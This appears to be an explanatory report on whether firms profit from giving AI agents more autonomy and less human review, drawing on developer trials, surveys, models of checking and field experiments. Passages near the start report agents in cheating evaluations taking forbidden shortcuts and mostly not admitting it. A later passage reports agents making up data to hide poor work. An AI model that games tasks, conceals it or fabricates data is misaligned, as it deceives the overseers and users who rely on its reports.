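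The table probably overstates what review saves, because an agent that cheats produces work that looks finished, and reviewers may catch less than 80% of it. The test results are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, for which Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between the best and worst models is far too large for that imprecision to explain. Faisal also notes that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers.

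Cheating rates also depend on the test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran cybersecurity tasks in which models could take forbidden shortcuts. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, four of the models cheated in 9.1% to 14.1% of 475 runs each, a much narrower range than Gray Swan's. When asked afterwards, most models did not admit doing anything wrong, so a reviewer can't rely on asking the agent whether it cheated. A firm needs the error rate for its own tasks, which no public ranking provides.

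### What formal models of delegation add

The insurer's condition assumes that a firm either reviews work or doesn't. In *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), the worker chooses how long to check. Checking a draft for longer makes finding any error in it more likely, but each extra minute helps less than the one before. In the paper's main example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, fixing it takes 10, and dealing with a missed one takes 600. Checking then saves time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error.

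Above that threshold, a worker who knows the AI's error rate and checks for the best length of time lets errors through in 0.85% of drafts, whatever that rate is. If the rate falls from 20% to 2%, the worker saves about 11.5 minutes per draft and the customer receives the same number of errors. Reliability improves only once the AI is so good that the worker stops checking. The exact result depends on Lijo's assumption about how people find errors, but it gives a reason to expect firms to use much of any improvement in AI to reduce checking.

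When the AI gets more than 8.5% of drafts wrong, trusting it too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. In Lijo's example, a worker who believes it is ten times more reliable than it is spends about 12 fewer minutes on each draft, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once someone has dealt with the extra errors. A worker who makes the opposite mistake loses about 7 minutes. Lijo also tested the effect of too much trust on an AI reviewer that checked figures against company filings. When told that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. The experiment used one AI model as the reviewer, so it doesn't show how people would behave.

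A firm must therefore know its agent's error rate before it can safely stop checking, and measuring that rate requires many audits. By Lijo's formula, our insurer would need to audit 239 claims in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that its agent's error rate is below the break-even of 1.25%. Even an agent with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass that test only about 30% of the time. The auditors would also have to catch every error, which the insurer's ordinary reviewers don't.

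Reviewers can be hard to bring back once a firm removes them. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models error detection as a combination of background evidence, human skill and an automated checker. The checker can substitute for human skill while it works, but if the checker breaks down, the firm depends on whatever skill it has kept. A firm should therefore weigh the yearly saving from dropping review against the cost of keeping some people in practice.

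In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee and Singh (2026) apply similar reasoning to whole jobs. In their model, a firm replaces a person with AI when the AI costs less, including a charge for the risk of unreliable work, legal exposure and damage to the firm's reputation. This charge differs between jobs, so a firm can do best by keeping people in some roles even where AI would be cheaper to run. The model also implies that better safeguards can lead to more delegation by reducing the risk charge. Banerjee and Singh assume that the cost of AI rises with capability no faster than pay rises with human skill. They don't test this assumption on data, and their results apply only where it holds.

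*Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (Sisodia, 2026) proposes a simpler rule for banks. They should let AI act by itself, within limits, where mistakes are minor or reversible and the bank can verify the work well, and leave decisions to people where neither is true. Banks seem to have been cautious so far. A 2024 survey by two UK regulators, cited in the paper, found that 55% of financial firms' uses of AI involved some automated decisions, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The survey is more than two years old, and regulation may explain the caution as much as profit does.

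### What falling error rates do to review

All this makes the second premise of the competition argument, that fewer checks make work cheaper, true for some firms and false for others, depending on the task, the model and how much of the damage the firm pays for. But AI error rates tend to fall as models improve, and that pushes firms towards less review. If the riskiest 20% of claims always contain 70% of the errors, the insurer's cheapest policy changes as follows:

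| Cheapest policy | Error rate, if the insurer bears the whole loss | Error rate, if it bears 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Review everything | Above 3.3% | Above 8.3% |
| Review the riskiest 20% | 0.36% to 3.3% | 0.89% to 8.3% |
| Review nothing | Below 0.36% | Below 0.89% |

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that firms will switch to cheaper controls fits the middle row, which covers a wide range of error rates. Hendrycks's scenario, in which firms stop checking because nothing needs correcting, fits the bottom row. A firm that pays for less of the damage reaches the bottom row at an error rate more than twice as high.

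The insurer may not stay in the bottom row of the table if it gives a better agent bigger decisions. Raising the cost of an error from $500 to $5,000 divides every threshold by ten. An agent that gets 0.3% of claims wrong could handle the small claims without review, but on the large ones the insurer would need to go back to checking the riskiest 20%.

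## Whether AI speeds up the work: trials with software developers

Software development is a good place to test the first premise, that AI makes work cheaper or faster, because programmers took up AI early and researchers have run several randomized trials with them.

The largest trials are also the oldest. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analyzed experiments at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each company gave a random subset of its developers GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a person types. Across 4,867 developers, those with the tool completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%. According to MIT Sloan, the companies designed and ran the experiments themselves, and less-experienced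 developers used the tool more and gained more from it.

The trials ran from January 2022 to May 2024, according to the registry entry that Peng (2024) filed under nearly the same title, so they predate today's agents. They also counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code that other developers can review before accepting. This count can rise without any more work being done, for example when a developer splits one change into two.

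### METR's 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, avoided this problem by fixing the tasks in advance. They work at METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. They recruited 16 developers of well-known open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. On average, the projects had 1.1 million lines of code and the developers had worked on them for five years. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

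For each task, the trial went as follows:

1. The developer described a real piece of work the project needed, such as fixing a bug, that would take two hours at most.
2. The developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI.
4. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, and submitted it for the project's normal review.
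5. The developer reported the total time, including any changes the reviewer asked for.

On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

Over 246 tasks, the developers took an average of 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to AI were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure corrects for this.

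The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%. On work that takes ten hours without AI, these developers would have thought they finished in eight hours with it, when they had actually taken almost twelve.

The developers predicted reasonably well how long their tasks would take. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. But they misjudged the difference AI made, so even their honest opinion would have misled a manager deciding whether to buy the tool. The difference is hard to notice because nobody does the same task both with and without AI.

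### Why the tools slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects so well that they needed little help. The projects were large and complicated, and AI made more mistakes in them. Much of what a contributor had to know was not written down, such as which odd-looking line of code an old feature still depended on. The AI's suggestions were also unreliable. Finally, the developers were optimistic about the AI, so they kept using it even though it slowed them down.

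The recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Three quarters of them said they read every line the AI wrote, and just over half said they often had to make major changes. One developer spent at least an hour trying to get AI to solve a problem, then threw the result away and did the work by hand.

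The evidence was mixed or missing for ten other explanations. One is inexperience with Cursor, which fewer than half of the developers had used before. Those who had used it were slowed down about as much as the others, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. Another possibility is that AI made the work easier but not faster. Some developers found that it took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. That can be a sensible choice for an employee, but an employer who pays by the hour has to pay for the extra time.

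These explanations are tentative, because 16 developers are too few to compare subgroups with much confidence. The main result also may not generalize, because experts working on mature code with strict reviewers are a hard case for AI. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and they expected more reliable models to help even these experts. The trial is good evidence that a popular tool can slow skilled people down without their noticing, but we can't infer much from it about the agents of late 2026, which are much better.

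### The 2026 update

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when developers were moving to coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR (2026) published these results in February:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
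| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means that the work took less time. The estimate for the original group moved from 19% slower in the first trial to 18% faster in the second, but METR described the second result as "a speedup of -18%", which a reader can easily take for a slowdown. Perhaps for that reason, *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, wrongly states that the second trial left the group's estimate essentially unchanged.

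Both of the new intervals include zero, so neither group's result rules out that AI made no difference. But the intervals for the original group and the returning developers overlap only between +2% and +9%, which suggests a real change. AI may not explain all of it, because only 10 of the original 16 developers came back and METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour.

METR itself considers the new estimates unreliable, mainly because of which developers took part and which tasks they submitted. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and AI cuts five of them to one hour but doesn't speed up the rest. All ten would take 20 hours by hand and 15 with AI, a saving of 25%.

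Now suppose the developer holds back three of the tasks that AI speeds up, to avoid the risk of doing them by hand. The remaining seven take 14 hours by hand and 12 with AI, a saving of only 14%. The coin flip is still fair, but most of the tasks that AI speeds up are left out of the trial. In response to a question from METR, 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks for this reason. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

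The trial also underestimates the saving when developers who benefit more from AI refuse to join. Suppose a second developer also has 20 hours of work and refuses to join, though AI would halve the time for every task. The true saving for the pair is 37.5%, because AI cuts their combined work from 40 hours to 25, but the trial's estimate stays at 14%. More developers than before told METR that they wouldn't do half of their work without AI, and the lower pay gave them less reason to agree to it.

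Two smaller problems probably bias the estimate in the same direction. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the abandoned tasks would have taken unusually long, the average time without AI came out too short. Other developers ran agents on several tasks at once and found it hard to say how long each had taken. A developer who spends two hours supervising three agents on separate tasks, and reports two hours for each task, records six hours of work instead of two.

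The argument about missing tasks assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI speeds up, but the first trial showed how badly they could misjudge its effect. A blogger's reanalysis of METR's data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), gives the assumption some support. TFD estimated a time saving of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This suggests that the developers' expectations contained some information, but TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a large contrast, and did not calculate how far chance could explain the gap.

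The average saving across TFD's whole sample was 6%. TFD arrived at about 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that AI helped them about as much as it helped the part of the sample that benefited more. The 20% figure is a rough estimate of how much selection could matter, since nobody has data on the missing half. METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its trial is only very weak evidence of how much.

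A better trial is possible but expensive. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and trials in which it sets the tasks itself so that developers can't hold any back. It could also assign each developer to work with AI or without it for the whole trial. That would remove the temptation to hold back particular tasks, but developers who dislike doing half their work without AI will object even more to doing all of it that way.

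### What developers report, and what their work is worth

Surveys are an alternative when trials become difficult. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, which would mean a task takes 67% less time, compared with 18% and 4% less in the second trial. The gap is very large, but it doesn't measure exaggeration alone, because the people, months and tasks also differed.

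Respondents gave lower figures when METR asked how much more valuable their work had become. The medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. In one version of the question, they estimated 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027. March 2025 was in the middle of METR's first trial, in which experienced developers were slower with AI and didn't realize it.

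METR had other reasons to doubt the answers. Its own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents gave figures of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could inspect published work by two of them and judged that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to respond. But the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month, which suggests that respondents did find it useful.

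Even an accurate answer about speed can overstate the gain in value. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR (2026) explains why using the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day. Before AI, writing a document and making a code change each take an hour, and the engineer does four of each. AI then halves the time for code changes. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and now produces four documents and eight code changes.

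There are three ways to measure the improvement:

- **The old tasks.** Four documents and four code changes used to take eight hours and now take six, a gain of 33%.
- **The new tasks.** Four documents and eight code changes would have taken 12 hours before AI and now take eight, a gain of 50%.
- **The value of the work.** This lies between the other two, because the engineer has more code changes but may not need them as much as documents. If value is the square root of documents times code changes, it rises from 4 to 5.66, or by 41%.

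The gap between the three measures grows as AI gets better. If a code change used to take five hours and now takes one, the gain is 67% on the old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on the new tasks. People also start doing what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which weren't worth the trouble before, such as building an elaborate dashboard for data they rarely look at. A developer who builds that dashboard in an hour instead of a week can truthfully report a very large speedup, even though nobody needed the dashboard.

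The order of the three measures depends on people knowing where AI helps them and choosing their work accordingly. If they are as mistaken as the developers in the first trial, they may take on more work that AI slows down, and the value of what they produce could fall. But METR's trials could also miss a real benefit, because developers chose their tasks in advance, knowing they might have to do them by hand, and were unlikely to choose a project that only AI makes possible.

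### What AI companies report about their own coding

The companies that build AI are among its heaviest users, and their figures from autumn 2026 are far larger than any in the trials. In November, Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for a planned sale of shares. According to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, the filing states that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, and that daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

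Google's experience suggests caution about what such figures mean. In April, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall. Engineers still had to approve that code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Yet in October Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research and development, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model. The report adds that AI is automating some parts of the process but that people remain involved.

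The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic a few weeks later. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile unless AI's help was important to particular steps but made little difference to the overall pace, or the situation changed quickly. They also had different purposes. The safety report was assessing risks, so an acceleration would have been a warning sign, whereas the interview was about a run of successful launches. Neither statement lets an outsider calculate how much faster the work went.

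The amount of code a company writes is a poor measure of what it produces. AI may use 200 lines where a person would have used 50. Some of the code is for tasks that are nice to have but not essential, and some replaces code that AI wrote badly the week before. The share of code that AI writes is an even worse measure. If an engineer dictated every line to a typist, the typist would write 100% of the code, but the engineer might get no more done.

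Writing code is also only part of an engineer's job. Suppose it takes 40% of the time, with the rest going to planning, review, testing and meetings. Even if AI made the writing 45 times faster, the job would still take about 61% of the original time under Amdahl's law (0.6 + 0.4/45). The engineer would get about 1.6 times as much done, which is still a large gain.

Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, reports that review has become the next bottleneck as AI speeds up the writing. *Vibe Coding* cites data from Faros AI, which collects records from the tools engineers use. By May 2026, individual developers in a panel of 22,000 across 4,000 teams were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output. These records can't prove that AI caused the bugs, but they matter to the first premise,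 which requires faster work at the same quality.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, tried to measure the amount of work done rather than the number of lines of code. It studied 41 core contributors to the public code of OpenAI's Codex and had three AI models estimate how many hours each change that went into the project would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, a contributor's changes added up to more than 24 estimated hours on 8% of working days, compared with 2% a year earlier. The share of days with at least 12 estimated hours rose from 15% to 25%.

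The recent figures are hard to explain unless AI helped a great deal on some days. But Epoch treats its estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. The estimates also varied by model, and for a typical change the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch spread the hours for each change over the days when the engineer saved code to it, so if someone thought about a problem for two days and saved code only on the third, all the work would count towards the third.

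Such figures come from firms and engineers with unusual advantages. The publisher O'Reilly describes an internal survey in late 2025 in which 132 Anthropic engineers reported a 50% productivity boost. Anthropic's staff can use Claude as much as they like, know how to get the best from it, and have reason to think well of it. An insurer's software department doesn't have the same expertise or the same stake in the result.

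### Where human review fits into these results

This evidence supports a weaker version of the first premise. AI slowed some experts down in early 2025, and it probably speeds up most developers now, by an amount that nobody has measured well. This gives a software firm a reason to adopt AI. But the trials compared using AI with not using it, so they can't show whether supervising it less would benefit the firm.

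In METR's first trial, a reviewer normally checked the finished work whether or not the developer had used AI. Developers who were allowed to use AI chose how much work to give it, so that group included some who asked it an occasional question and others who let an agent edit files. Cui and colleagues studied a tool that left nearly every decision to the developer.

In the first trial, developers spent about 9% of their time with AI reviewing and cleaning up its output. This suggests that even if they had skipped all of that and nothing had gone wrong, the tasks would still have taken about 8% longer than without AI (1.19 × 0.91 = 1.08). Using the tool less would have helped those developers more than trusting it more. When an agent writes most of the code, as at Anthropic, review takes up a larger share of the time developers still spend, and trusting the agent more could then be the better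 choice.

METR's survey asked respondents what they permit AI to do and how they review its work, but METR has not yet analyzed the answers. Some comparisons of coding assistants with coding agents come closer to varying how much autonomy the AI has.

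## Whether more autonomy beats less

The competition argument depends most on its second premise, that AI makes work even cheaper or faster when it does more by itself and people check it less. Researchers have rarely tested this premise directly. A few have varied how much an AI system does before a person steps in, and a few others have varied whether a person can overrule it, but very few of them measured profit.

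### Coding assistants and coding agents

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared a coding tool that has little autonomy with one that has a lot, by giving both to the same people. The study took place in April and May 2025 with 20 students who used GitHub Copilot every week and had never used a coding agent. Copilot writes code on request, but its users in this study had to set up the software, run the code and test it themselves. The agent, OpenHands running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, can do all of this from a description of the task.

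Each student used the tools in random order, had 40 minutes with each, and worked on the same type of task throughout. Some tasks involved collecting and analyzing data from the web, while others involved adding a feature to a large program or fixing a bug in one. Chen and colleagues chose problems that existing agents had not solved alone.

| | Copilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 25% | 60% |
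| Student's own time per correct solution | 25.1 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Total time, including the agent's work | 25.1 minutes | 27.9 minutes |

The agent halved the time students spent working, but students who just watched it would have finished no sooner than with Copilot. An employer saves time only if people do other work during the 15 minutes they spend waiting, and one participant described "just kind of sitting there". The agent also increased the number of correct solutions, which is a gain however people spend the wait.

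The study is small, however. A rough 95% interval for the 35-point difference in correct solutions runs from 6 to 64 points. The standard errors suggest that each student attempted one task per tool, in which case the average time for Copilot comes from only about five solutions. Three of the paper's four authors are also affiliated with All Hands AI, which develops OpenHands.

Unlike Copilot, OpenHands could search the web and run programs itself, so the two tools differed in more than autonomy. Only students using OpenHands solved the two data-analysis problems, which depended on those abilities. Comparing OpenHands with a version that had the same abilities but stopped for approval before each step would have shown how much the approvals reduced performance.

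The extra autonomy also made the work harder to oversee. More than half of the students said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, and one had to ask the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file. Overall, the students preferred to keep using Copilot. Poor understanding does more harm at a company, where somebody has to maintain the code afterwards, than in a 40-minute exercise.

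### What became of the agents' code

Records from real software projects provide larger but less controlled evidence. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) examined 37,623 pull requests on GitHub. Five commercial agents opened 33,596 of them, and people opened the other 4,027. The requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so they reflect much older agents than those available when the paper came out in September 2026. Kraishan followed the accepted changes for 90 days to see whether developers reverted (undid) them.

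| Who wrote the change | Share accepted | Share of accepted changes later reverted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 6.1% |
| People | 76% | 11.5% |
| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% |
| Devin | 54% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot (as an agent) | 43% | 12.5% |

Codex's revert rate was about half the human rate, while Devin's was clearly higher than the human rate. The other three agents' rates did not clearly differ from it.

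The revert rates cover only changes that projects accepted. Of every 100 changes that Copilot proposed, projects accepted 43 and later reverted about 5. Nobody knows how many of the other 57 would have caused trouble if projects had accepted them too. Low revert rates among changes that passed human review are therefore weak evidence for removing that review.

Codex's results are better evidence for giving AI more autonomy. Only 5.4% of its requests have a review on record, compared with 51.2% of Copilot's, yet its changes still lasted better than people's. Perhaps its users didn't need the reviews they skipped. But developers choose which tasks to give an agent, and they may have given Codex easier ones. If nobody reviews a project's code, there may also be nobody who notices when a change needs undoing. Kraishan's method is also imprecise. It looked for messages about reverting in later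 changes to the same file, so it could count the reversal of someone else's work and miss a bad change that a developer rewrote without mentioning a revert.

The type of task seems to matter a lot. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, studied 9,428 agent requests in 489 projects up to November 2025. Projects generally accepted narrow, well-defined changes more often than changes that required a broad understanding of the code. The 2,275 accepted agent changes in a further comparison introduced bugs about as often as the same number of human changes, or less often. Agents in 2025 could evidently do acceptable work when people chose the tasks and filtered the results.

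### An adviser, a coach or a delegate

Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, kept the AI model the same and varied only what it could do. They had 243 people play a trading game in groups of three. Each player held colored chips that were worth different amounts to different players, so a good trade left both sides better off. On each turn, one player proposed a trade and the other two accepted or declined it. Every group played three games in random order, each with a different kind of help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash:

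- An adviser suggested a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore.
- A coach commented on the player's planned move before the player made it.
- A delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it.

Players could also play any turn without the help. Zhu and colleagues scored each group by its total gain as a share of the largest possible. Groups without AI had scored 0.537 in an earlier study of the same game.

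| Help available | Change in group score compared with no AI | Players who would choose it again |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | +0.006 | 44% |
| Coach | +0.026 | 15% |
| Delegate | +0.084 | 19% |

The remaining players wanted no AI at all. The delegate raised the score by about 16%, and a result that large would occur only about 3% of the time if the delegate made no difference. However, Zhu and colleagues tested three kinds of help, which made a chance finding more likely, and the figure rose to 10% after they corrected for this. The estimate is also suspiciously high, because it implies a score of 0.621 for groups that used the delegate only some of the time, while groups made up entirely of AI agents scored 0.595 in simulations.

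Zhu and colleagues attribute the pattern to a "human filter", meaning that players often ignored or changed the adviser's suggestions and fell back on cautious, even swaps. But players also had little time to consider the advice, because the model took more than 10 of the 60 seconds allowed for a turn. The delegate acted without waiting for them. The results therefore partly reflect rushed review, and an insurer with a day to consider each claim might get more out of an adviser.

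The gains from delegation also spread to players who didn't delegate. In the delegate games, even the trades that people proposed by themselves created more value, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that players without AI help gained 21.6%. Each player's own gain from access to the delegate was small enough to be due to chance. These shared gains are good for the group, but they weaken the case for a competitive edge.

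### When human overrides lose money

The best evidence for taking decisions away from people is older than today's AI agents. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) worked with an American car parts retailer whose algorithm identified poorly selling products to remove from each store. The retailer's merchants could overrule the algorithm, and did so more than half the time, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). In a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products, the retailer followed the merchants' overrides in some stores and ignored them in other, randomly chosen stores.

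Merchants' overrides of the algorithm reduced profitability by 5.77%. This is close to an ideal test of the second premise, because the stores used the same algorithm and differed only in whether people could overrule it, and the result was measured in money. A retailer that let its merchants overrule the algorithm would have been at a disadvantage against one that didn't.

But on new products, the merchants' overrides raised profitability by more than 23%. A new part has no sales history for an algorithm to learn from, but merchants can ask their suppliers how it is selling at car dealerships. The overrides still lowered profitability overall because most of the products were not new.

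A firm can use this difference by letting merchants overrule the algorithm only on new products. If new products bring in $10 of every $100 that a store earns under the algorithm alone, this policy would raise the total to $102.30. Letting merchants overrule the algorithm on everything would lower the total to $94.23. Partial autonomy is therefore the best of the three policies in this example, and to apply it the retailer needs to know only how long it has sold each part.

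In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) found a similar pattern among managers at 15 firms that introduced a hiring test. The jobs were low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or answering calls. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. Workers stayed longer at locations that had introduced the test. However, managers who more often chose lower-rated applicants over higher-rated ones hired workers who left sooner. At the firms that recorded output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that these workers made up for it by being more productive.

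*Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes this as a finding that relying on test scores works better than letting managers use discretion. That claim goes further than the data, because all the managers had discretion and differed only in how they used it. The managers who overruled the test most may have been worse at hiring in other ways. Hoffman and colleagues also couldn't see job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down would look like one who had ignored the test.

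### Why removing discretion helped

The car-parts algorithm and the hiring test both had narrow tasks. The algorithm decided whether a product should stay on the shelf, and the test predicted how well an applicant would do in a particular job. Neither task required interpreting a vague request or weighing several goals against each other.

The firms could also measure the result. Profit per product and days in a job are easy to count, so an error shows up in the records even if nobody reviews the decision. This lets a firm oversee decisions without slowing them down. When the retailer compared profits between stores, it checked the algorithm more thoroughly than any merchant could by looking at one product at a time.

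Feedback came quickly or in large amounts. The median worker in Hoffman and colleagues' data left after 99 days, so the company behind the test could soon compare applicants' answers with how long they stayed. Stock of car parts turns over only about once a year, but thousands of products in many stores still produce a lot of data. A merchant gets much less feedback, because keeping a slow-selling part on the shelf doesn't show what another part would have earned in its place.

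People are also inconsistent, and a system can beat them just by applying their own rules every time. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson*, researchers modeled each salesperson at an aluminum retailer using that person's past prices, then showed the salespeople what their own models would charge. Profit on the quotes rose by 11%, even though the models had less information than the salespeople, who could talk to the customer. The retailer made this gain while leaving the final say to the salespeople. Further analysis suggests that the model's price would have been more profitable than the salesperson's in most cases, though not all.

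These results don't transfer easily to AI agents. A hiring test can only produce a rating, and a wrong rating results in one bad hire. An agent with access to email and a bank account can make many more kinds of mistakes, including some that a firm couldn't predict from any record of past decisions.

### AI job interviewers

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested an AI agent that ran the interview stage of hiring by itself. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, they randomly assigned about 67,000 applications to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The agent used the same guide as the recruiters and could ask follow-up questions. A human recruiter then reviewed every interview and the applicant's test scores and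 decided whether to offer a job.

Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of applicants assigned to the AI and 8.70% of those assigned to a person. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. Of the PSG recruiters surveyed, 61% had predicted that AI-led interviews would be worse. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. They attribute the gain mainly to the AI conducting interviews more uniformly than a large staff of recruiters while still responding to what each applicant said.

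The trial supports delegating a whole stage of work, but not cutting back on review. Applicants got AI-led interviews much sooner after applying, which matters because they often approach several recruiting firms at once and may take the first offer. But recruiters needed about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as human-led ones, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. They had to start from the recording, without the knowledge they would have gained by conducting the interview themselves.

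The gain may also have come from how recruiters made their decisions. In the human group, the same recruiter conducted the interview and judged it. In the AI group, recruiters judged interviews they had not conducted, and they gave less weight to the interview and more to the language test. Hoffman and colleagues' results suggest that relying more on a test may itself improve hiring. PSG could have obtained part of the benefit without AI by having one person interview and another decide.

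About 5% of applicants ended the AI interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and 7% of interviews had technical difficulties. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position at PSG after the study. He advises in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured roles best.

### Agents on longer and more open-ended work

An interview that follows a guide is much easier to delegate than a job in which someone has to decide what needs doing. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents with human workers in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The agents wrote code for nearly everything, even visual design, which people mostly did by working on the screen. The agents produced worse work than the people did, and often made up data to disguise its shortcomings.

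When an AI agent invents data, removing checks is more dangerous than one would expect from the error rate alone. For example, an insurer's agent that cannot read a scanned receipt might enter a plausible amount instead of leaving the field blank. A clerk or a simple program would notice a blank field, but an invented amount makes the claim look complete, so a quick review is likely to miss the error unless the reviewer opens the receipt.

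### How far better models have moved the line

If better models make more autonomy worthwhile, developers might finish more work when they get a better model. Hua (2026) tested this in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, using a US export control directive that in June 2026 cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 and compared them with 8,908 who used Claude Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Most of the Fable 5 users had to switch to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 percentage points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks.

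Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests accepted within a week by 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also looked at developers who switched to newer Claude models in 2026. Across five upgrades, their acceptance rate fell by 0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2). The number of requests accepted per week rose by 2.4% compared with developers who did not switch (interval −4.9% to +10.2%). None of these changes is clearly different from zero.

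The acceptance rate had little room to rise because it was already about 95% before the upgrades. In a sample of 2,019 requests, the developer who opened the request also accepted it 95% of the time, and 90% of the requests had no approval from anyone else. These developers already had almost no outside review, although they may have read the code themselves. A better model could have saved them effort or improved the code without changing how often they accepted their own requests. The share of requests that failed an automated check did not clearly change after the upgrades either, which is evidence against a large improvement in quality.

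Hua suggests that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older model could already do. Their requests did not become more ambitious after the upgrades, judging by the length of the descriptions, the number of files mentioned and the share of new features. But the comparison covers only the week before and the week after each release. A team might need months to trust an agent with larger tasks and reorganize its work around it, so these results show only that people don't delegate much more as soon as a better model arrives.

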